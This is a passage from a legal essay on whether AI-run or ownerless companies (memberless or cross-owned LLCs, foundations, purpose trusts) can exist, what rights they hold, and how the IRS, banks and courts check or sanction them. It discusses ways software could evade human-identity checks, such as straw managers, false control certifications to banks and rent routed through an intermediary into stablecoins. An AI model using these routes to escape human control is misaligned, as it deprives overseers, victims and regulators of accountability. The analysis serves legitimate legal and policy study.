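| Cayman foundation company | Anyone the memorandum gives that right | The Grand Court, if the constitution's own procedure fails | The court can wind it up, and the constitution can let others do so |
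| Cayman STAR trust | The enforcer | The court | Under its terms, or if a court cannot save its purpose |
| Delaware purpose trust | The enforcer | The Court of Chancery, for the enforcer | Under its terms |
| Uniform Trust Code purpose trust | A person whom the trust or the court appoints | The court, for the enforcer | Enforcement stops after 21 years in states that keep the limit |

A zero-member LLC would give software more freedom than any of these forms if it survived, because nobody would hold an office with the power to overrule the program. But it might not survive, particularly in Delaware or New York. A foundation does not have that weakness, but its board and the state authority make the software's control much less secure. A Cayman foundation company can clearly exist without members, and software-controlled companies might fill every post except that of secretary. A founder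 who could find a willing secretary would probably have a safer vehicle than a zero-member LLC, but it would permanently depend on a licensed person or firm.

Dana could also combine a trust with an LLC. She would transfer her membership in Elm House LLC to the trustee of a Delaware purpose trust set up to keep the operating agreement in force. Delaware lets a trust be a member, so Elm House would never be memberless and the 90-day rule would not apply. If Oak House were the enforcer, the software could sue a trustee who tried to change the agreement. By default, certain changes to the trust itself would also require the enforcer's written consent.

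This combination is better protected against dissolution than a zero-member LLC, although a judge might share Scherer's objection that an arrangement serving no human is absurd. It is less protected against betrayal, because the trustee would hold the only membership. A trustee willing to break the trust could try to rewrite the agreement and switch off the program before Oak House reached a court.

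## What rights such a company could exercise

If a company survives the departure of its last human member, the software controlling it can use whatever rights the company has. LoPucki calls these "effectively rights of the algorithm" and lists examples from owning property to spending money on political campaigns. Bayern argues the same for private law. Others reply that a company's rights come from the people in it and would lapse if nobody were left.

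The reply is much stronger for some rights than for others. An LLC statute gives the company itself the power to own a house or sign a lease. The Supreme Court has extended constitutional protections to companies, usually by pointing to the people associated with them. Pollman's *Corporate Personhood and Limited Sovereignty* also distinguishes a corporation's legal personality from its constitutional treatment. A court could therefore deny Elm House some constitutional protections and still enforce its leases.

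### Property, contracts and staff

Under Delaware's LLC act, a member has no interest in any specific property of the company. The house belongs to Elm House, so Dana's departure does not affect the title. Elm House can also buy another house without a human signature, because a buyer does not normally sign the deed. To sell or mortgage a house in Ohio, the program would have to authorise a person to sign for the company and acknowledge the signature before a notary or similar official.

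Most contracts can be formed without a human. Section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act lets two programs form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. The federal E-Sign Act of 2000 also protects such contracts, as long as the program's action is legally attributable to the person to be bound. Both statutes count an LLC as a person, and Elm House's operating agreement makes the program's acts attributable to the company.

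Larger deals involve more scrutiny. LoPucki notes that a buyer in a merger or a sale of major assets usually wants a letter from the company's lawyer confirming that the company properly authorised the deal. A cross-owned Elm House could show the lawyer its operating agreement and the written consent of its only member, Oak House. If Elm House had no members, it would have no such consent to show, and a careful Delaware lawyer might refuse to sign the letter while it was unclear whether the company had already dissolved.

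Elm House can also employ people. Federal law requires an employer to check each new worker's identity and right to work. Workers cannot check their own papers, so the program would probably need to find an outside agent before its first hire. LoPucki expects that software could recruit even the directors of a public company whose shares it controlled, since large companies typically pay directors $200,000 to $400,000 a year for four to eight meetings. He adds that respected people sat on Facebook's board although Mark Zuckerberg, with 55.9 per cent of the votes, could remove any of them. Recruiting would become harder if software-controlled companies got a reputation for crime, as LoPucki predicts they will.

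Elm House can also form more companies. Delaware's Secretary of State doubted that an AI agent could start an LLC, but an existing LLC is a legal person and can start one. LoPucki quotes Bayern's remark that legal personhood, like fire, "can be granted by anyone who already has it". Two companies that the program controls could also become the partners in a limited partnership.

### Lawyers, witnesses and licences

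A company can sue in its own name, but in federal court it must appear through a licensed lawyer. The Supreme Court confirmed this rule for corporations in *Rowland v. California Men's Colony* (1993), and federal courts also apply it to LLCs. State courts generally follow the same rule, although many let an employee handle small claims. *Human Indignity* imagines a superintelligent program that acts as its company's lawyer and swamps opponents with frivolous lawsuits. Under the present rule, the program could do most of the drafting, but a human lawyer would have to sign each federal filing and could face sanctions if it was frivolous.

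The lawyer also needs a client who can give instructions. Under the American Bar Association's model rules, a lawyer for an organisation represents it through its "duly authorized constituents", such as its officers, employees or shareholders. In a cross-owned company, Oak House, as a member, could instruct the lawyer. In a zero-member company, the authority to give instructions would have to come from the operating agreement, and the tenant's lawyer would probably challenge it. If the tenant's lawyer wanted to question Elm House under oath in a federal case, the company would have to name a human to testify. It could hire someone and brief them from the program's logs.

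Ownership can also determine which court hears the case. Federal courts hear many ordinary disputes only when the parties are citizens of different states. In *Bank of the United States v. Deveaux* (1809), the Supreme Court held that a corporation was not itself a citizen and looked to its members instead (Blair and Pollman 2015, *The Derivative Nature of Corporate Constitutional Rights*). Congress has since given corporations citizenship, but federal courts still determine an LLC's citizenship from its members. For a cross-owned Elm House, a court would trace its membership to Oak House and back again without finding a citizen. Elm House would probably have to bring such a case in a state court, where this rule does not apply.

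Licensing rules can involve a human more closely in the company's daily work. Elm House may rent out its own house in Ohio without a real estate licence, but it would need a licensed broker to manage other owners' houses for a fee. A building company in California must have a qualified individual supervise its construction work. Software could hire such people, but they would have more to lose than a typical straw director, because a regulator could end their careers for supervising badly.

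### Who owns what the software creates

A company that hires a human can still have problems with copyright. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, applied to register copyright in a picture and named his program, the Creativity Machine, as its sole author. The Copyright Office refused, and in March 2025 a federal appeals court upheld the refusal because the Copyright Act requires a human author (Justia, *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, 2025). On 2 March 2026, the Supreme Court declined without comment to hear Thaler's appeal (Bomboy, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*, 2026). The Court could still consider human authorship in a later case (Morgan Lewis, *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted*, 2026).

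Copyright law treats an employer, which may be a company, as the author of what its employees create at work. Thaler also claimed the picture on this basis, as if the program had been working for him, and an ownerless company would need the same argument. Goodwin's *DC Circuit Holds That AI Cannot Be an Author Under Copyright Law* (2025) explains that the appeals court also rejected this argument, because a human must first create the work even when an employer ends up owning it.

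Suppose Elm House's program writes and illustrates a guide for landlords. The company can sell the guide and own the files, but anyone who buys a copy may reproduce it. If a human employee writes the guide instead, Elm House owns the copyright. A freelance writer could transfer the copyright to the company by contract. Elm House could also keep the program's unpublished methods as trade secrets, which need no human author.

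The ruling is less of a problem for an AI-run company with a human owner. Wolters Kluwer's *Thaler v. Perlmutter* expects it to have little practical effect, since an applicant can name the person who created, operated or used the AI as the author. Thaler tried this argument too, but he raised it too late for the court to decide it. Dana might have claimed to be the author of the guide while she ran Elm House, but after she left, nobody would be operating the program.

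*Allen v. Perlmutter*, a case in Colorado about an image from the generator Midjourney, concerns how much a human user must contribute for an image to be copyrightable. The government argued in the U.S. Copyright Office's *US Reply Brief and Cross Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) that the image was not copyrightable, although Allen had picked it from several results. The case was still pending on 28 May, according to Faegre Drinker's *Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright Office’s Human Authorship Requirement?* (2026). A victory for Allen would help people who write prompts, but it would not help a company whose program writes the prompts itself.

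Patent law has a similar gap. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), a federal appeals court held that only a human can be an inventor.

### Constitutional protections

The American Constitution does not mention corporations. Reyes (2021), in *Autonomous Corporate Personhood*, identifies three theories that judges and scholars use to decide which constitutional protections corporations have. The aggregate theory treats a corporation as a group of people who keep their rights when they act together. The artificial entity theory treats it as a creation of the state, with only the rights the state allows it. The real entity theory treats it as something that exists independently of both those people and the state. The Supreme Court has never settled on one of these theories.

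| Protection | Leading case | Did the reasoning rest on people in or behind the company? | Claim of an ownerless company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against state laws that impair contracts | *Dartmouth College v. Woodward* (1819) | Yes, on the founders and donors | Fairly strong |
| Equal protection | *Santa Clara County v. Southern Pacific Railroad* (1886) | The Court gave no reasons, but scholars point to shareholders' property | Uncertain |
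| Due process | *Noble v. Union River Logging Railroad* (1893) | The Court explained little, but scholars again point to shareholders' property | Uncertain |
| Against unreasonable searches | *Hale v. Henkel* (1906) | Yes, on the corporation as an association of individuals | Weak |
| Against self-incrimination | *Hale v. Henkel* (1906) | No, the Court relied on the state's power over what it creates | None, as for any company |
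| Political spending | *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010) | Partly, but also on the public's interest in hearing the speech | Fairly strong |
| Religious exercise | *Burwell v. Hobby Lobby* (2014), under a statute | Yes, on the beliefs of the owners | Very weak |

*Hale v. Henkel* appears twice because the Court gave corporations one protection and denied them another. It protected them against unreasonable searches because it considered a corporation "but an association of individuals under an assumed name". LoPucki also cites a 1986 case in which the Court accepted that Dow Chemical could expect privacy inside its buildings. But people worked in Dow's buildings, and it is harder to say whose privacy an inspector would invade by entering a room that contained only Elm House's computers. Elm House's tenants would still be protected against searches of their homes.

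A company has no privilege against self-incrimination, so prosecutors can demand its records, although they cannot make a human owner testify about her own incriminating plans. If a program ran the company, its reasoning logs would be company records, and prosecutors could obtain something close to the program's thoughts. Delaware's draft presumes intent, so prosecutors would depend less on the logs there.

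An ownerless company might keep the right to spend money on politics, which many people would not want it to have. In Dan-Cohen's thought experiment, the ownerless corporation kept supporting political candidates after dismissing its staff. *Citizens United* protects independent corporate spending, such as on advertisements, but left in place the federal ban on corporate gifts to candidates. *Human Indignity* therefore overstates the decision when it warns that wealthy AI-run companies could make unlimited donations to politicians. Advertisements can still be influential, though, and a company with no owners to pay can keep accumulating money. *Human Indignity* calculates that $1 million invested for 150 years at the past century's rate of return would become $1.6 trillion. With inflation at 3 per cent, that would be worth about $19 billion in today's money.

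### Whether the protections would lapse

Blair and Pollman argue that the Supreme Court has never given a corporation constitutional rights for its own sake. Some of its rights are derivative, protecting the people the corporation represents, and others are instrumental, protecting people outside it. Blair and Pollman think a court considering a derivative right should identify a specific group of humans and check that they joined together for a purpose related to the right. The court would find no such group in a cross-owned or memberless Elm House.

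Suppose a city proposes a cap on rents, and the program has Elm House spend $50,000 on advertisements against it. The city then bans political advertising by companies with no human owner. Elm House has no members whose speech the ban restricts, but it could argue that voters are entitled to hear its arguments. That would be an instrumental claim, which Blair and Pollman consider weaker and more open to regulation. The city could probably defend its rule more easily if it only required the advertisements to disclose that no human owned the company, since *Citizens United* upheld disclosure rules.

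Joo (2015), in *Corporate speech & the rights of others*, also concludes that the Court has protected corporations for the sake of other people. He infers that denying corporations First Amendment rights would change little about money in politics. By the same reasoning, a court that denied Elm House any rights of its own might still strike down the city's ban to protect the voters.

Reyes reaches a stricter conclusion about companies that software runs with little or no human involvement. The aggregate theory cannot apply to them because there are "no natural persons to aggregate". She also rejects the real entity theory, because the software was only somebody's property before the state created the company. That leaves the artificial entity theory, under which lawmakers can decide what rights to give the company. Reyes suggests a "Limited Personhood" that lets an injured customer sue the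 company but includes few of a human's rights. By contrast, she would consider giving more rights to a blockchain organisation whose members vote directly than to an ordinary corporation.

Her proposal concerns what the law should be, and the older cases do not all support it. Dartmouth College had no shareholders, yet the Supreme Court protected its charter from the state of New Hampshire. Chief Justice Marshall wrote that the college distributed its donors' gifts as they would have done "had they been immortal". Dana could say much the same of Elm House if it follows her instructions after she is gone. But the college had human trustees and students, and Marshall stressed that the founders wanted people they approved of to govern it.

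Judges have also extended these rights to corporations whose shareholders have little in common. Blair and Pollman say that by about 1910 the largest corporations could no longer credibly be treated as representing an identifiable group of investors, but the Court kept giving corporations rights. LoPucki may therefore be right about the first cases, because a judge might apply the usual rules without asking who owns Elm House. But if the government raised the question, the lack of a human owner would give the judge a good reason to distinguish Elm House from earlier cases, especially on searches and religion.

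### Rights of the company and rights of the software

Even if Elm House kept all these rights, the program would not legally have them. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) distinguishes fictional persons, such as companies, from non-fictional persons, such as human beings, whom the law recognises as already existing. A human being's "legal identity" carries permanent rights, such as freedom from slavery. Forming a company around an AI system does not bring the system closer to that status.

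The owner of an art supply business, for example, is a separate person from the business but can have a legal right to control it. An AI system is an object in law, so it cannot have a right to control the company built around it.

Suppose a technician replaces Elm House's program with one of his own. The old program has no legal claim. Elm House could sue the technician for interfering with its computers, but its lawyer would now take instructions from the new program. LoPucki's word "effectively" matters because the software benefits from the company's rights only while it controls the company.

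Alexander and colleagues also doubt that a company's officers could have a duty to comply with an AI system's requests, since the law does not treat objects as capable of speech. Bayern's operating agreement largely avoids this objection because it treats the program's output as a fact, not as speech. Alexander and colleagues further claim that fictional persons must ultimately be associated with non-fictional ones. This is true of nearly all existing companies, but ordinary LLC statutes do not require it, and cross-ownership relies on that omission.

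Holding a right is different from controlling a company that holds it, and the difference would affect anyone who wanted to make a binding promise to an AI system. Ryan Greenblatt and Kyle Fish have experimented with offering Anthropic's Claude financial incentives, and have donated money to a charity it chose. Alexander and colleagues suggest that such offers might work better if Claude could hold assets in its own name. A company could hold the money for Claude, but Claude would have no legal claim to it if whoever controlled the company decided to spend it on something else.

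## Registered agents, banks and ownership disclosure as barriers

Bayern's argument is about whether Elm House can exist without a human. The firms and agencies it deals with after formation could still stop it from doing business by insisting on a human name and checking that the name is real. Most ask for a name, but few look closely at what the named person does.

### From the state filing to the tax number

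The state filing is the easiest step, because Elm House's Delaware certificate need not name its members or managers. The Ohio Revised Code's *Section 1706.16 Articles of organization* (2021) similarly requires the company's name, the agent's name and street address, and the agent's signed acceptance, but not the names of owners or managers.

The registered agent can be a firm, but Delaware's LLC act also requires Elm House to give the agent the name, address and telephone number of a human who can receive the agent's messages. If Elm House has no such contact, the agent may resign, and Elm House's certificate lapses unless the company appoints a new agent within 30 days. That could end an ownerless company much faster than a lawsuit. But the contact can be an employee or a hired representative with no duty to supervise anything, and federal anti-money-laundering rules don't make American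 formation agents verify who their customers are.

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) is stricter. A company needs an employer identification number to hire staff and usually to open a bank account, and the application for one must name a "responsible party". The IRS's *Responsible parties and nominees* defines this as someone who owns or controls the company and directly or indirectly manages its money. Unless the applicant is a government body, the responsible party must be a person, not an entity. An archived version of the page allowed an "individual or entity", and Mondaq dates the change to May 2019, so when Bayern first published his argument in 2014, Oak House could have been the responsible party for Elm House.

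The IRS also bars nominees, meaning people with limited authority during the company's formation and little or no control over its assets. As written, this rule excludes someone who only signs what a program sends. But according to IRS staff guidance, the online application requires the responsible party's Social Security number or individual taxpayer number. A valid number is good evidence that the person exists, but it does not show whether that person controls the company.

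Foreigners who have neither number cannot apply online, but according to the National Law Review, international applicants can apply by phone, fax or mail. The IRS instructs an applicant whose foreign responsible party cannot get a number to write "foreign" or "N/A". The application still names a human, but the IRS has no American number to check the name against.

The IRS also issues only one employer number per responsible party per day. This limit would only slightly slow down software that was making copies of its company. One front man could obtain numbers for all 100 companies in the earlier wiring example in a little over three months.

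A cross-owned pair would also have an odd tax problem. Crawford (2026), in *Why Every AI Agent Should Have Its Own LLC*, notes that a single-member LLC's income normally counts as its owner's for federal tax. Elm House's rent would count as Oak House's income, which would count as Elm House's again. The program could probably avoid this by having both companies elect to be taxed as corporations.

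### What a bank must ask

American banks apply two tests to a new company customer, under a rule from the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the U.S. Treasury. The ownership test covers every individual who directly or indirectly owns at least 25 per cent of the company. The control test requires one individual with significant responsibility for running it, such as a chief executive or managing member. The bank must verify these people's identities, but it may accept the customer's word that they are the ones who own and control the company, unless it has reason to doubt this. In a bank agreement from the payments company Increase (2026), the person opening the account certifies that the information is accurate "to the best of your knowledge".

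A cross-owned Elm House could pass the ownership test without naming anyone, as many ordinary companies do, for example when five people own 20 per cent each. It could not pass the control test this way, because that test has no exception for a company run by software, so the program would have to hire a manager. If the manager could actually stop a payment, the certification would be true, but Elm House would no longer be an algorithmic entity in LoPucki's sense. If the manager could only sign, the certification would probably be false, and lying to a bank can be a federal crime.

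The bank may also see the clause in the LLC's operating agreement that puts the program in charge. The financial technology company Meow requires the agreement even where state law does not, because it establishes who may open accounts, according to the company's *Business Banking Account for an LLC*.

International standards are looser on this point. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets anti-money-laundering standards, tells banks to look first for humans with a controlling ownership interest. If there are none, or if the bank doubts that they control the company, it looks for humans who control the company by other means. If it still finds nobody, it identifies whoever is the senior managing official.

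This fallback makes sense for a large company with thousands of small shareholders. For Elm House, the bank would record a hired manager's name after establishing that no human owned or controlled the company. A company with no senior official should not get an account, because the standards call for banks to turn away customers they cannot finish vetting.

A company that takes card payments or sends money by software usually needs a payment processor too. Processors work through banks, so they tend to ask for much the same information about owners and managers as banks do. The terms of Increase, one such processor, also require whoever registers a business to be over 18.

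| Checkpoint | Who must be named | Must it be a human? | Who checks | If no human qualifies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delaware filing | The signer and the registered agent | No | The registry, lightly | An existing company can sign |
| Registered agent | A contact for messages | Yes | The agent | The agent may resign, and the certificate lapses after 30 days without a new one |
| Tax number | The responsible party | Yes | The IRS, mainly by taxpayer number | The IRS should not issue a number |
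| Bank account | Owners of 25 per cent or more, and one person in control | Yes | The bank | The bank should refuse |
| Payment processor | The person registering, and usually the people a bank would ask about | Yes | The processor and its bank | The company cannot register |

### Manfred and Aineko LLC

On 1 May 2026, ClawBank, a project that builds financial tools for AI agents, announced that its agent Manfred had formed a company by itself. JBizNews reports that ClawBank, in a post on X, cited the registration of Aineko LLC in Ohio and said the agent had received no direct instruction to form it. Manfred also had an employer identification number, an insured bank account and a cryptocurrency wallet.

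The story is based on ClawBank's own statements. Justice Conder, the developer behind the project, emailed CoinDesk that "to the company's knowledge" no AI agent had done this before. Claw Times and TodayOnChain's *AI agent forms its own company, gets ready to trade crypto* both draw on CoinDesk's article. Griffin (2026) apparently does too in *ClawBank AI Manfred forms its own US corporation and gets bank account*, and adds that a human developer is behind ClawBank.

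*Manfred Has an EIN* (2026) is an enthusiastic post about the episode by BlockEden.xyz, an infrastructure company that sells services to blockchain projects. It asserts that no human signed the founding documents. But it also points out that the tax form requires a human responsible party, so either ClawBank named Conder or someone else, or the form was inaccurate.

ClawBank probably named a human on the application. A later Claw Times article says Manfred applied through the IRS website and received the number in seconds. The website requires a Social Security or individual taxpayer number, and Manfred has neither, so it presumably entered somebody else's. The bank would also have needed a human for its control test, and Ohio law required somebody to sign as the company's agent.

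ClawBank had not publicly identified this person when BlockEden.xyz wrote about the case. Conder is the obvious candidate because his firm, Fraction Software, is in Kent, Ohio, but nothing public confirms this. Ohio does not require articles of organisation to name an owner, and the IRS keeps tax-number applications confidential.

The company almost certainly needed a human's details, although Manfred's manifesto includes the line "I do not need permission to exist." ClawBank seems to have shown that an agent can fill in and submit the forms. This partly answers the Delaware official who doubted that an agent could get past the "human touches" in the state's rules.

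### Services that keep a verified owner

Other businesses now sell the same service and say openly that a human is involved. Meow launched its version on 28 May. In Meow's *Form Your LLC in Claude*, a founder describes how Claude asked what type of company he wanted, in which state, under what name, and who the beneficial owner was. He then proved his identity on his phone with his Social Security number, driver's licence and a selfie, which was the only step that needed him. Crawford says the process takes about fifteen minutes, including opening the bank account.

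Naive, another provider, charges $249. According to Naive's *Introducing /formation*, every founder must pass an identity check before the agent can submit a filing. A third service, Clawprint, comes closest to Bayern's design. According to its listing on ClawHub, a site that distributes tools for AI agents, a human "sponsor" is the legal owner, and an operating agreement delegates authority to the agent. The sponsor must be an American citizen or resident with a Social Security number. ClawHub has flagged the tool for suspicious patterns, which might make founders reluctant to provide that number.

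These are human-owned, AI-run companies, and the checks work as intended when the company opens its account, but they are less effective against what the owner does later. Dana could form Elm House through Meow, pass every check honestly, and withdraw as its member a month later. The company would then have 60 days to tell the IRS about a new responsible party. The bank might not find out until it next asked about ownership, which Increase's agreement allows it to do periodically. If the bank then closed the account, the program would need to find another bank without Dana to take the selfie for the identity check.

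The services also make it easier to divide a business into many thinly funded companies. Crawford recommends a separate LLC for each AI agent, all under one parent company, so that someone who sues over one agent's mistake can normally reach only that LLC's assets. Naive suggests a "disposable LLC" for a risky experiment. A named human owns all of these companies, but someone harmed by one of them may find as little money to recover as in the wiring example.

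Software that has a bank account may still be unable to use it freely. PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won't Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026) reports that four of the largest American banks set the same limit in October, letting outside agents view customers' accounts but not move money on their own. Yang's *How Smaller Banks Are Giving Agents Access to Accounts* reports that smaller banks are more willing. Meow's accounts, for example, are with Grasshopper Bank. An ownerless company would need only one such bank, so the four banks' limit is more an inconvenience than a barrier.

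### The retreat from ownership reporting

Bank checks would be harder to evade if the bank could compare a customer's answers with a government record. The Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 was supposed to create one by requiring most small American companies to tell FinCEN about anyone who owned at least 25 per cent of them or exercised substantial control. FinCEN assumed in its guidance that every company would have at least one such person. If Elm House had no owners, it could have complied only by finding a human who really had substantial control.

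Reporting began in January 2024. An interim rule exempted domestic companies in March 2025, and a final rule made the exemption permanent from 14 August 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies*. FinCEN also said it would delete the information Americans had already submitted. BlockEden.xyz lists the act among Manfred's legal problems, but Aineko LLC was an Ohio company formed more than a year after the interim rule, so it was exempt from reporting.

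Randall (2026) reports in *FinCEN rule "essentially dead" for U.S. firms, compliance experts warn* that the exemption now covers 99.9 per cent of companies. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke says that only companies formed abroad and registered to do business in a state or tribal jurisdiction must still report. A Marshall Islands company that registered in Ohio would therefore face a disclosure rule that a Delaware company does not, so a founder who wants secrecy has a reason to form the company in the United States.

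State attorneys general have challenged the rule in court. If they win, domestic companies might have to report their owners again, according to Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN’s Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule*. Banks must still ask who controls their customers, and they had hoped the database would help (Sanneh, 2026, *Beneficial ownership regime's demise removes tool for banks*). PYMNTS's *FinCEN Killed the Beneficial Ownership Database but Banks Still Need the Data* (2026) predicts that large banks will build or buy their own tools for tracing ownership, while small banks will depend more on outside data firms. If so, the banks most willing to admit AI agents may also be the least able to trace who owns a company.

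New York's LLC Transparency Act took effect on 1 January 2026. It borrowed its definitions from the federal act, so the federal exemption narrowed the state law too. In December 2025 Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed a bill that would have given the state act separate definitions. The act therefore initially covered only LLCs formed in other countries that register in New York, so an ownerless New York LLC would not have to file.

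The European Union is moving in the opposite direction. From 10 July 2027, a single anti-money-laundering regulation will apply in every member state, with an ownership threshold of normally 25 per cent and a separate test for control by other means. A company that finds no beneficial owner must say so, explain why, and give details of all the humans who are its senior managing officials, whom the regulation does not treat as substitute owners. This improves on a register that lists a hired manager as if he owned the company, because an investigator could search for companies that claim to have no owner.

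The regulation will also apply to some foreign companies. If a cross-owned Elm House LLC bought a flat in Lisbon, it would have to file ownership information in the EU, though it has no such duty in Delaware.

### How often the checks work

A requirement to ask for identity documents is useful only if firms follow it. In *Global Shell Games* (2014), the political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman ran a field experiment to test whether they do. They posed as consultants who wanted to form a company confidentially, and sent more than 7,400 emails to about 3,700 company-formation firms in over 180 countries. They varied the emails at random. Some senders seemed to come from low-risk countries such as Norway, while others had profiles that suggested corruption or terrorist financing. Some emails mentioned the international rules on identification, and others offered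 to pay extra.

Of the firms that replied, 48 per cent did not ask for proper identification, and 22 per cent asked for no identity documents. Mentioning the international rules did not make firms noticeably more careful. Firms in well-known tax havens followed the rules more often than firms in rich countries, and American firms were among the least likely to follow them.

Averages like these understate the problem, because a customer needs only one careless firm. If each reply independently had a 22 per cent chance of coming from a firm that asked for nothing, a customer who received ten replies would have a 92 per cent chance of finding at least one such firm. A program can send these enquiries at almost no cost.

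The experiment is more than a decade old, and the researchers stopped before forming companies through the firms they emailed, so some firms might have asked for documents later. It also tested formation agents, who are generally less strict than banks. When the same researchers later approached banks around the world on behalf of shell companies, the banks treated risky-looking applicants little differently from safe ones. This finding is more worrying for anyone relying on banks to notice that a company has no human behind it.

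Banks can be deceived even when they check a company's registration. Pape (2026), in *How a fraud ring weaponized New Jersey business filings*, reports that eight people pleaded guilty in an $11 million scheme. They altered or invented records in the state's business registry, then opened accounts at about 30 institutions in the names of the companies that payments were meant for. The banks apparently relied on the false records in the registry.

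### How far cryptocurrency replaces a bank

A program can create a cryptocurrency wallet without giving a name or applying to anyone who could refuse. It generates the secret key that controls the wallet and can start receiving money within seconds. Manfred's wallet can reportedly handle more than 30 currencies. A company that sold software for cryptocurrency and bought its computing power the same way might never need a bank. Bayern's network of Bitcoin vending machines is a similar business.

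Elm House is harder to run like this because its tenants earn dollars, and the county and the mortgage lender expect dollars. To convert its cryptocurrency, it would ordinarily use an exchange, and American exchanges must identify their customers too. Even products designed for AI agents tend to start from a verified account. For example, the trading agent described in The Next Web's *Coinbase launches an AI agent that can trade crypto* acts for a user and can connect to that user's main Coinbase account. Manfred also moves money between its wallet and a bank account.

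The program could instead pay a human to handle Elm House's dollar transactions. A property manager might collect the rent in his own bank account, pay the plumber and the county, and send the rest to Elm House's wallet as stablecoins. His bank would check him and might never learn about Elm House's ownership. An extra 3 per cent fee for this would cost Elm House about $55 a month on a rent of $1,850. The manager would take some risk, because someone who regularly moves money for others may need a licence and may have to identify his clients. He could also keep the rent, and Elm House would then have to hire a lawyer and sue him.

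The arrangement would work less well for buying a house. A seller who expects $350,000 in dollars will usually want it through a bank or closing agent, and a property manager who received that much from an anonymous wallet would have to explain it to his bank.

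## Dissolving, sanctioning and seizing the assets of an ownerless company

Suppose Elm House gets its bank account, a faulty boiler injures a tenant, and the program running the company does not pay her. The company has no owner she can pursue and no manager the police can arrest. Courts can still do a lot, because most of their tools act on a company or its property and work without a human owner or manager. But courts do need an address where the lawsuit can be served, a bank that obeys court orders and, for cryptocurrency, the secret key.

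### Suing a company with nobody in it

A lawsuit starts with service, the formal delivery of the claim to the defendant. The tenant can serve Elm House through its registered agent. If the agent has resigned and the company has not replaced it, she can serve the Secretary of State instead under section 18-104 of the Delaware Code. An ownerless LLC is therefore easy to sue, even if no human at the company reads the papers.

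If Elm House ignores the lawsuit, she can ask for a default judgment. The court will generally accept her factual allegations about liability as true, but it cannot award more than she asked for in her complaint.

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives in the United States, won a default judgment against Ooki DAO, a defendant that was much harder to serve. Ooki DAO ran a blockchain platform on which people used borrowed money to bet on cryptocurrency prices. The company bZeroX LLC had run the platform until August 2021, when it transferred control to the DAO. The CFTC alleged that the company's founders expected the transfer to put the platform beyond regulators' reach.

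Ooki DAO had no registered agent, and the CFTC could not find anyone to accept the complaint. The agency asked the court for permission to serve the DAO through the help chat box and discussion forum on the DAO's website, according to Proskauer's *From Code to Consequence*. Kramer Levin's *Ooki DAO Default Judgment* reports that the court agreed and later found that the DAO had received actual notice.

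Nobody appeared in court for the DAO. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Default Judgment* (2023) called this a "strategic decision" and imposed a penalty of $643,542, or $214,514 for each of three violations. It also prohibited further violations and ordered the removal of the website, which the judge thought might be the only way to make the prohibition effective. The CFTC (2023) said that the order extended to any firm that hosted the site or provided its domain name, so the court could rely on those companies to carry out the order when it could not make the DAO comply.

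The Ooki DAO case is weaker evidence about software with no humans involved. The court could treat the DAO as an unincorporated association because people held its tokens and voted on its business. The CFTC also relied on acts by the founders and token holders in the United States to establish jurisdiction. A program with no token holders would have no members to form an association. Elm House avoids this problem because an LLC is already a legal person, which supports Bayern's point that giving software a company makes it easier to sue.

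### Looking for somebody behind the company

Claimants against DAOs have also tried to make token holders pay. In *Samuels v. Lido DAO*, Andrew Samuels lost money on Lido tokens he had bought on an exchange and sued both the DAO and four investment firms that held many of its tokens. Dolphin CL, LLC argued that Lido was "just autonomous software that runs without human management" (Davis Wright Tremaine's *Samuels v. Lido DAO* (2025)). Winston & Strawn's *DAOs Watch Out* reports that some token holders had formed an LLC to appear in the case and prevent a default judgment, which weakened that argument.

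The judge rejected it in November 2024. Under California law, two or more persons who carry on a business for profit as co-owners form a partnership, even if they do not intend to. Each partner is normally liable for the partnership's debts. The judge found it plausible that the investment firms Paradigm and Andreessen Horowitz were partners, because Samuels alleged that they had taken part in Lido's governance.

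The title of The Defiant's *California Rules Governance Participants Are Liable for Lido DAO's Actions* overstates this ruling. The decision only let the case proceed, and the judge accepted that later evidence might show the firms were not partners (DL News). In September 2025 the court ruled that any right to arbitration had lapsed through delay, but it did not settle the partnership question (Donoho, *Key Crypto Class Action Trends And Rulings In 2025*, 2025). Another California court had reached a similar preliminary result in 2023 for token holders in Ooki's predecessor, according to Goodwin's *Court Holds All DAO Governance Token Holders Can Be Held Responsible* (2023).

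These rulings would not help Elm House's tenant find a human to hold liable, since the company has no token holders and is not a partnership, but they might help her recover money from other companies. An LLC counts as a person, so if Elm House and several sister companies ran one rental business as co-owners, she could argue that they were partners and that each owed her the full amount. That argument is untested, and she could still collect from the sister companies only what they owned.

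Piercing the corporate veil has a similar limit, because a court needs somebody behind the company to hold liable. In a cross-owned pair, that would be the other company, Oak House. The court might also hold Dana liable if she had set up Elm House to cheat people and then left. If she left an honest business that the program later ran badly, the tenant would probably need to show that she had been negligent herself.

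### Ending the company and taking charge of its property

A tenant cannot ask a Delaware court to dissolve Elm House, because only members and managers can. However, the company's certificate of formation lapses if the company fails to replace a registered agent, and the state can cancel the certificate for unpaid taxes. Neither process requires a trial or an owner, but a program can avoid both by paying its bills on time. The LLC act also has a procedure for reviving a company.

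The more useful power is in section 18-112 of the Delaware Code, *Judicial cancellation of certificate of formation; proceedings* (2021), which lets the Attorney General ask the Court of Chancery to cancel an LLC's certificate for "abuse or misuse" of its powers, privileges or existence. Persistent fraud would presumably qualify, but it is much less clear that lacking a human owner would if the company otherwise obeyed the law. Only Delaware can end a Delaware company in this way. Ohio could restrict the business Elm House does in Ohio, but the company would continue to exist.

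When the Attorney General wins a cancellation case, the Court of Chancery can appoint a receiver, who takes charge of the company's assets, pursues its debtors and pays its creditors.

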